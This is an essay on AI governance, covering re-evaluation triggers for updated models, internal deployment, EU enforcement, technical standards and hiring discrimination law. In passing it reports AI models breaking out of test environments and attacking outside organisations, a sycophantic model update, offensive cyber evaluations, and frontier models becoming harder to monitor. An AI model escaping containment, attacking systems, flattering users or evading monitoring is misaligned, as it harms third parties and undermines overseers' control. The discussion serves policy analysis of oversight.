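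The UK's AI Security Institute measured the same effect for hacking in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It let models attack simulated networks, including a corporate one that took 32 steps to compromise. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved the results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need more money but no extra skill to do the same, so a test at the lower budget could seriously understate the danger.

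Repeated attempts help an attacker just as repeated testing helps a bad update pass. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same way, so the gain is usually smaller. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy with an intrusion, which either gains access or doesn't, but much harder with instructions for making a pathogen.

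An evaluation can become outdated even if the provider changes nothing, because prices can fall. Suppose testers allow ten attempts per task because they think a criminal would spend at most $1,000. If the price of an attempt falls by 90%, the criminal can afford a hundred attempts, and the old result no longer reflects what a criminal could do with $1,000.

People other than the developer can also train the model further. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an openly available model on just 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. Making it think for longer, with no more training, raised its score on a 30-question mathematics contest from 50% to 57%. That is a gain of about two questions, which is weak evidence by itself. The brief training matters more for governance, because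 the developer of an open model may never learn that somebody has done it.

The Code partly accounts for this. Testers must get as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could, using comparable tools and prompts. The company must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model's abilities, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Such a list works like an expiry clause, which Zietsman claimed AI governance documents lack. It is useful only if the conditions are specific enough for the company to monitor, such as "a tenfold fall in the cost of running the model" rather than "significant advances in AI".

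### Six triggers compared

Suppose a developer tests a model in January, without internet access and with a fixed amount of computation per answer. The weights then stay the same, but the developer gives the model a web browser in March and triples the computation per answer in May, and in June a customer writes software that makes the model much better at long tasks.

| Trigger for a new evaluation | Browser in March | More computation in May | Customer's software in June |
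|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | No | No |
| Inference compute (computation per answer) | No | Yes | Only if the software uses more |
| New affordances (tools and permissions) | Yes | No | If it adds tools |
| Measured jump in ability | If the developer retests with the browser | If it retests at the new setting | If it tests with that software |
| Six months elapsed | In July | In July | In July |
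| Company judgement | If the company thinks it matters | If the company thinks it matters | If the company knows about it |

Early frameworks relied heavily on training compute to trigger new evaluations, since it is easy to calculate. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The time limits allowed for improvements made without a large training run.

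Later frameworks depend more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for an assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and significant changes in how it deploys an existing one, such as releasing the weights. It also covers incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A company can discover this only by testing, so the last trigger works only if the company runs at least a quick test on every update.

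The Code addresses this with two levels of testing. Signatories have to run lighter, often automated, tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, training compute, inference compute, user access or other measures. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Signatories also have to update the Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools, more inference compute, new uses, serious incidents and better test methods. If a signatory changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

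In the example, this rule should apply to the browser and the extra computation before customers get either, if the developer considers their effects material. It is harder to apply to the customer's software, which the developer would have to discover through monitoring.

The Code also requires a company to report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission on a draft of the Code in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that regular reports on adherence and adequacy would take safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents. It proposes that companies instead update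 their reports after major shifts in a model's risk. The objection is reasonable when nothing has happened since the last assessment. But the June software in the example could cause a major shift without the company noticing, and a fixed deadline would give the company a reason to check.

To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk, but it must not know of any other difference that would. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. Comparing with a fully assessed model, rather than just the last update, limits the slow decline through small steps described earlier. But companies make the comparison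 themselves, and they can use the exemption to avoid outside testing and six-monthly reports.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions.

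Like the Illinois Act, both laws leave large developers to define "substantially modified" in their frameworks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes the requirement that a framework describe how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A developer could set the threshold at a fourfold increase in training compute, and then none of the three changes in the example would count. It could instead choose a five-point increase on a hacking benchmark, and all three might count if it retested under the new conditions.

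Developers who set the definition themselves can revise it as they learn which changes matter, without waiting for a legislature. Publishing it lets outsiders compare companies and criticise a weak rule. But a company can set a high threshold to avoid publishing reports.

| Rule | Who decides that a change is material | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | Outside testers whom the company invites |
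| EU Code of Practice | The provider, if it has "reasonable grounds" | The AI Office, through Model Reports, information requests and its own evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, by criteria in its framework | State officials, who see summaries of risks from internal use; protected whistleblowers can report concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, by criteria in its framework | State officials, who see similar summaries and keep a register of large developers |

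In every row, the company makes the first decision. The rules differ more in what happens next. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either state law, whereas the EU can demand access to a model. The rules for this access, presented in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, have been in force since 10 August 2026. They cover the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts. An EU official can therefore have an update tested, but first needs a reason to suspect that it was material.

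Someone inside the company also has to be responsible for noticing when a change calls for a new evaluation. The Code has companies assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for providing assurance that the process works. The person in charge of monitoring must not also run the part of the business that creates the risk. This separation matters for updates because an engineer trying to meet a launch date has an incentive to call a change minor. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties and provides a checklist for companies.

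### Models in use before release

A developer can use a model internally for months before customers see it, including to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Employees can change the system prompt or connect the model to other systems. Outsiders receive none of the user reports and press coverage that follow a public release.

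Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the EU and US rules. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. Assessments are tied to particular moments, although internal systems can change daily. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do.

California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so it could refer to how many staff use the model, for how many hours, or how much the company relies on the results. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that many internal models should legally count as on the market, because the AI Act's preamble covers a model that its provider has built into a system and put into service. No court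 has tested that reading. If it is wrong, the AI Office may see only the company's general framework and any incident reports until the model is released.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change separately, it may never have to disclose anything between reports. In California and New York, large developers must send officials a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. This limits how long they can go without disclosing anything, but the officials receive conclusions without the underlying test data.

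Fully assessing every internal checkpoint would be excessive, because researchers need to train unsafe models to study them and most experimental versions are never used for real work. Kwon and Casper accept that a poorly chosen threshold could discourage useful research. A change in permissions might be a better trigger than a new checkpoint. Someone has to grant a model access before it can alter the company's code base or launch training runs, which gives the company a definite point at which to test it.

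Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. An evaluation required only at release would have come too late to prevent either incident. Both arose from testing, so the rules for tests have to cover the security of the test environment as well as the results.

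### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 several companies released models without safety reports or published the reports afterwards. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI also did not announce the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, because it considered the change too subtle.

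OpenAI's view of GPT-4.1 was defensible, since the company already had models that were better at reasoning and therefore probably more dangerous. But customers could not check that, and they kept using GPT-4.1 for a long time. The snapshot Facchini audited will have been available for 21 months when it shuts down in January 2027. A model behind the frontier at launch may still become more capable as people build better tools around it.

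Calling a release experimental is harder to justify when the public can use it, because the label does not change who has access or what the model can do, and the risk depends on both.

All these releases came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and before California's law took effect. A provider that signed the Code and considered a model like GPT-4.1 no riskier than an earlier one would now have to document the comparison for the AI Office. A delay like Google's would be close to the 15 business days that the Code permits, but the AI Office would already have an interim report. The public might still see little, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

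### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk. The office also opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. These channels could help it learn about changes that a provider had considered too minor to report.

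A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. A recall order would have to identify those versions and cover redirected names as well as the model named in the original report.

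The AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies had voluntarily supplied documents that it judged insufficient, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to the news service Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

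The question about changed risk assessments matters because, under the Code, a serious incident is a reason to reconsider whether a model's risks are still acceptable, even if the company has not altered the model. If OpenAI or Anthropic had left its assessment unchanged after the breaches, it would have to explain why that assessment was still sound.

The Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

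The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents occurred during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission's position would fit the purpose of the rules better, since a model that breaks into a network does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. That does not settle what the exemption covers, however, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest the question in court.

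The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. With 40, the office can investigate a serious incident, but it probably cannot examine every routine update from every provider.

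In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. The reported questions support their concern, since officials asked about breaches that the companies had already made public, and nothing in the reports suggests that the AI Office had found an update wrongly classified as minor. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to conclude that the office never will.

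### Evaluators inside laboratories and a compulsory wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed stronger rules for American developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

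The evaluators would address a weakness shared by the rules in the table, because someone outside the company could see a change as it happened. Kwon and Casper make a similar comparison with US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and have real-time access to monitoring data. If an internal model gained new permissions in February, an evaluator in the laboratory could notice without waiting for a quarterly summary. The arrangement would work less well if the company chose the evaluators, paid them or could stop them from reporting what they saw. Evaluators who spend years among the staff they check may also become reluctant to raise problems.

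The wait would apply to internal use, which most current rules cover poorly. It would also give testers two to three times as long as the 20 business days in the Code. But somebody would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and people would dispute that much as they dispute material changes. The law would also have to require a comparison between each model and the last one that went through the process. Otherwise, a series of small improvements could add up to a much stronger model without triggering a wait.

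If a laboratory produces a new generation every six months, a delay of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. Customers could still wait months longer for better medical tools or security fixes, and a foreign competitor not covered by the law would not have to wait.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies support rules that they can afford but smaller rivals cannot. This is a serious concern about mandatory assessments, because they aren't much cheaper for a small company. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that the Act's compute threshold could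 soon cover hundreds of models. That would burden companies far from the frontier.

The charge is less convincing when applied to the wait. Only a company that has built a much stronger model has to wait, so the rule would mainly delay leaders such as Anthropic. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine who would write the thresholds and appoint the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong.

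The case for independent evaluators is stronger than the case for a ninety-day wait. The wait would be of little use if nobody had the access to run good tests, and it would end before anyone knew how customers' tools would improve the model. An evaluator who stayed on could test the model again once those tools had improved it.

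## Statutes and technical standards: fixed wording and slow revision

To impose the waiting period that Amodei suggests, Congress would have to decide how to write "a much stronger model" into law. It could set a numerical threshold, such as ten times the training computation of the company's previous model, but that might be out of date within a few years. Or it could keep the loose phrase and leave companies and courts to argue over what it means.

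People who say that law cannot keep up with AI often mean both that legislators take too long to revise laws and that they wrote them too specifically to begin with. Faster revision would answer the first complaint and looser wording the second.

| | Its owner can revise it quickly | Revision takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | A provider's list of retirement dates | The US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests |
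| General wording | A company's published principles for its model | The 1964 US ban on discrimination in employment |

Most of the trouble comes from texts that are both specific and slow to change. OpenAI can correct a wrong shutdown date in an afternoon, and the ban on discrimination is general enough that nobody has to amend it when an employer switches models. Guidelines that prescribe a method for paper tests cause trouble if no agency replaces them.

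### What precision costs

In law, a rule is a precise command, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a standard is a general one, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. This legal sense of "standard" is unrelated to technical standards.

The usual economic account, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to create, while a standard costs more to use, because each person has to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. People also follow rules more closely if they can find out cheaply what the rules require.

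Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be crude, such as a ban on all software that screens applicants, or it can run to fifty pages. A judge applying a standard can weigh two facts or twenty. So replacing a rule with a standard does not necessarily make the law simpler, and may only postpone the complicated part until a judge applies the standard.

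Ageing can be added to this account with a little arithmetic. Suppose a rule costs D more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody uses it. If people use it m times a year and it lasts T years, it is worth writing when

m × T × s > D

If D is €2 million and s is €5,000 of legal advice, the rule has to be used 400 times before it goes out of date. That means 40 uses a year if the rule lasts ten years, or 400 if it lasts one. Thousands of employers screen applicants with software, so even a short-lived rule on how to test it could be worth the effort. The calculation leaves out the harm an outdated rule does while it remains in force, which may exceed D.

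General wording also creates problems, which fall on companies rather than legislators, though it gives companies some power too. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law demands "accuracy" and nobody has published a measure of it, each provider's internal documents become the working definition. Courts may later judge the provider by its own measure. The article proposes a useful test of any AI rule: whether a regulator can use the rule to check a company against something other than the company's own choices.

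Its example of what can go wrong is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard gave an acceptable error rate or described an adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction. A published limit on errors might not have prevented the scandal, since the agency could have ignored it, but the families and their lawyers could have cited it.

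### The AI Act: from proposal to postponement

The EU's AI Act shows both complaints at work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text, with a new chapter on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
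| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for hiring tools and other high-risk uses |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for those uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned |

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council of member states added the chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the text.

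The delay helped, although this is normally described as a case of slow law. If the EU had adopted the proposal within a year, the Act would have had no rules for the most important models, and legislators would have had to start again. The problem was the proposal's categories, which were too specific to cover a product that nobody in the negotiations had yet seen.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The EU passed it in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act, and it took effect six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time, rather than betting on a delay, had spent money they could have kept for another sixteen months.

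The same law bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The 2024 list of prohibited practices included neither. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Its drafters sensibly combined precise and general wording. They defined the forbidden images closely, but a provider that never intended its system to make them is liable only if the images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art, so a filter that satisfies the law in 2026 may fall short in 2028 even if the text is unchanged.

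### An exemption for tools that stay the same

The postponement also affects updates. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties begin, they apply to it only after "significant changes" in its design. The preamble explains this in terms of manufactured goods: once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

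A hosted hiring tool is not supplied in separate units. Suppose the logistics firm starts using its tool in November 2027, and in January 2028 the provider points the alias at a new model. The firm's instructions and software stay the same, but a different model now scores the applicants. It is hard to say whether the design has changed significantly. The Act words this test differently from "substantial modification", so even a settled meaning for that term might not decide the question.

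If a change of model ends the exemption, the firm has a reason to keep using an old snapshot and leave its faults unfixed. The exemption will end when the provider eventually retires that snapshot, so the Act would gradually come to apply as old models are withdrawn. If a change of model does not end the exemption, the firm could use a succession of new models for years under an exemption meant for old products. Authorities should treat a change of model as ending the exemption, at least where the new model noticeably changes who gets an interview. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

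### The 10²⁵ threshold

The clearest example of a number fixed in the Act is the threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The general legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the usual advantages of a rule. A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it, and officials do not have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. At that price, the rule also covers companies much smaller than the industry's largest, and the cost of reaching the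 threshold halves whenever the price of computation does.

Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in August 2024 could then be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the computation that a model uses to answer questions, which can make it more capable too.

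These trends create a dispute about whether to raise or lower the threshold, which engineers can't settle because the answer depends on the rule's purpose. If the EU wants to regulate every model above a certain level of danger, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but if it wants to regulate only the few companies at the frontier, it should raise the threshold as computation becomes cheaper.

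Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. In both cases, officials apply the general test where the threshold misclassifies a model. The Commission can also change the threshold itself by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

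The 10²⁵ figure is specific, but the Commission could probably replace it in under a year, which is not especially slow by the standards of EU law. The politics are harder, because a lower figure would bring new companies under the Act and a higher one would release some that critics want supervised.

### How a private committee's document gains legal force

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU expects technical standards to explain what that means in practice. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national standards bodies, and industry experts do much of the drafting. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard.

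Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If the logistics firm measures accuracy as a standard prescribes, an official who disagrees has to explain why that measure isn't good enough, whereas without a standard the firm has to justify a measure of its own.

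The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) dates the Commission's announcement of it to 19 October, 41 months after the request.

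The Commission has not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It refers their providers to the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. If standards for high-risk systems remain unavailable, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that do give this presumption. To write them, officials would need technical knowledge that they have so far relied on the committees for.

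Just Security notes that industry participants in standards committees have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and that standards bodies often lack the money for the work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which announces a request to the Commission concerning the organisations that write these standards. A company can comment on a draft fairly easily through its national standards body, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know that the committee exists.

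### Dated and undated references

A law can cite a technical standard through a *dated* reference, which names one edition (such as EN 18286:2026), or an *undated* reference, which means whatever edition is current.

A dated reference ties the requirement to one edition of a standard, as in the US agency rules described earlier. If CEN and CENELEC publish a better edition in 2028, a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites that edition.

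An undated reference stays current, but it lets a private committee change the law. An employer could comply with a test one day and break the law the next because experts had voted for a new edition of the standard. Voters could not remove those experts, and the employer might have to pay for a copy to find out what had changed. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and it ruled in 2024 that the Commission should have disclosed four of them to organisations that had asked for free access.

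Dated references are better for legal duties, provided officials review new editions promptly. A law could give the regulator 90 days to accept or reject each edition, with public reasons, and let companies use the old or new edition during a transition. The committee would still do the technical work, and someone accountable to voters would decide when it became binding. A voluntary company policy can reasonably use undated references, because nobody is punished when the text changes.

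### Standards for processes and standards for tests

EN 18286 sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality. It supports a section of the Act that requires providers to have written procedures for tasks such as testing, managing data and handling modifications. The logistics firm might have to name the person who approves a new model and keep a record of the decision. Such a standard goes out of date slowly because the firm can follow the same procedure whichever model it uses.

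ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is similar in this respect. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article from a German consultancy, discusses the two together and raises the question of what evidence now counts under the AI Act. The answer matters to companies that already hold an ISO 42001 certificate, because only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. Like other approvals of a process, neither certificate shows that a particular model ranks applicants fairly.

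A product-test standard would specify how the firm should measure whether its tool works. Such a standard is more informative but much harder to keep current. If a committee published a fixed set of 1,000 test CVs, providers might train later models on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the internet. Scores would then rise even if the models were no better at judging real applicants.

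The committee could avoid much of this by standardising how testers build a test. It might require 1,000 applications from the past six months, two recruiters who score each one without seeing the model's answer, and a stated margin of error. Each tester would use new cases, which a later model could not have memorised. Results from different firms would be harder to compare, but the method could remain usable through many releases.

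The management standard probably came first because people can agree to keep records without agreeing on what level of accuracy is enough. Until the test standards are available, a provider can have a legal presumption in favour of its procedures while still defining for itself the accuracy those procedures are supposed to protect.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that hurried legislation is a greater danger than outdated law. In Dickinson's history, which runs from the printing press to comic books and ChatGPT, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then demand new statutes. Many of the fears look silly a generation later. The general law of fraud, contract and liability for injury already applies to new technology because it was not written for a particular technology.

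The argument holds even if AI is harmful. Legislators lack the detailed knowledge to write good rules for a changing technology, so they get much of it from the companies they mean to regulate, which are well organised and can shape the rules to suit themselves. An agency that later wants to correct a mistake faces so many procedural steps that it may not try. Rules written for today's products therefore tend to stay in place, and small competitors suffer most. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that required social media companies to verify users' ages, after which the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

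The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a moral reason for keeping laws stable in *The Morality of Law* (1964). People can obey the law only if they can plan around it, so a government that changes its rules too often fails the people it expects to follow them. For example, an employer that signs a two-year contract for hiring software needs some idea of what the law will require in the second year.

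The history of the AI Act supports both writers. Its original categories did not cover general-purpose models, and legislators changed the dates of the high-risk duties before those duties had applied. A short general law on discrimination and liability would have needed neither correction.

However, changing the law less often does not keep it in good condition. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how obsolete, unlawful or unenforceable provisions build up. Politicians get credit for new laws but little for repairing old ones, and no institution is responsible for removing defective provisions. The US Code runs to about 33 million words. In the 1980s, Justice Department officials spent two years trying to count the federal crimes in it and gave up. This build-up is as much a problem for Fuller's planner as frequent amendment is, because people cannot plan around laws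 that even the government cannot find.

Relying on courts also means waiting for somebody to suffer harm, notice it and sue. That is tolerable for a misleading advertisement, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, since the first case might come after thousands of deaths. Stable law also spares employers unexpected duties, but it doesn't protect applicants when the model changes without warning. Dickinson's preference for changes that are "rare, modest, and general" is a good default for ordinary commercial uses, but it is much less persuasive for rare disasters, where judges may have few small cases to learn from.

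### Whether an applicant could prove discrimination

Hiring should be the best example for those who favour general law, because Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, whichever model an employer uses.

Title VII does not explain how to measure unfair disparities or how an employer can show that its test is justified. As Just Security explains, federal agencies supplied that detail in 1978 for paper-and-pencil tests, and neither they nor Congress has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Even an old, general law like Title VII therefore depends on a specific text that is decades out of date.

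Parts of the 1978 guidelines have aged well. Under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, officials generally treat an impact ratio (the measure in New York City's audits) below 0.8 as evidence of a problem. An investigator can apply this rule to any model, because it depends only on who gets selected. The guidance on justifying a test has aged less well. An employer can show that test scores predict job performance by comparing the scores of people it hired with their later performance, but that can take a year or more. By then the provider may have replaced the model twice, and the study would justify a tool the employer no longer uses.

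Updates also make it harder to prove a breach. Suppose five models screen applicants in turn during a year, each handling 200 men and 200 women. The third model passes 50% of men and 38% of women, while the other four pass 50% of each sex.

| Decisions examined | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | Chance of a gap this large with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third model only | 100 of 200 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | About 2% |
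| Whole year | 500 of 1,000 | 476 of 1,000 | 0.95 | About 28% |

A woman rejected by the third model would have a reasonable statistical case if her lawyer could isolate that model's decisions. Over the whole year, the gap looks like chance. Title VII also generally requires her to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult if the employer recorded only the model's alias. The prohibition still applies after every update, but proving a violation may depend on whether anyone kept a list of model versions.

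General wording also gives enforcers much discretion. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. The text of Title VII stayed the same and applicants could still sue, but the government became less likely to help them. Anyone who favours stable law has reason to count such changes in enforcement as instability too.

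### Companies that replaced rules with reasons

AI companies face a similar choice when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

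Kaplow's trade-off applies here too. A company cannot foresee every conversation, so a set of rules meant to cover them all would be enormous and still have gaps. Keeping firm rules for the worst cases also makes sense, because one mistake there would do more harm than many needless refusals.

But a court that applies a general standard publishes its reasons, and later courts usually follow them. A model applies the company's principles afresh in millions of private conversations. Each new model may interpret those principles differently, so their practical meaning can change five times in a year even if the wording stays the same. Outsiders can test whether a model obeys a ban on giving certain instructions, but testing whether it shows "care" is much harder. A company that moves towards principles should therefore publish more worked examples and test every new release on them, as a substitute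 for precedent.

### Delegated rules

The most common remedy for slow statutes is to delegate the details, as with the Commission's power over the 10²⁵ threshold. This works well when legislators have already decided what the number is for, because the agency then has a question that experts can answer.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left too much undecided. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but the government planned to define the important terms later by regulation. According to Just Security, companies, unions and academics all objected that they could not judge a law whose content did not exist yet. The bill died in 2025.

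An agency with the power to write rules may also fail to use that power, or lose it. The EU's 2026 amendment took away the Commission's power to impose a binding template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to suit the plan to their product, but leaves inspectors with less uniform documents to compare.

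### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Those who want to keep the law have to get it renewed, which is appropriate for a number that everyone expects to go out of date. Sunset clauses are a poor fit for basic duties, which could lapse because a parliament is deadlocked.

Drafters can limit the danger by choosing what happens after expiry. If the 10²⁵ presumption lapsed in 2030, the Act's general test of high-impact capabilities would remain, and the Commission could still designate models one by one. Designation would be slow and contentious, but no dangerous model would automatically fall outside the law. A threshold should not have an expiry date unless a general test would still apply after it lapses.

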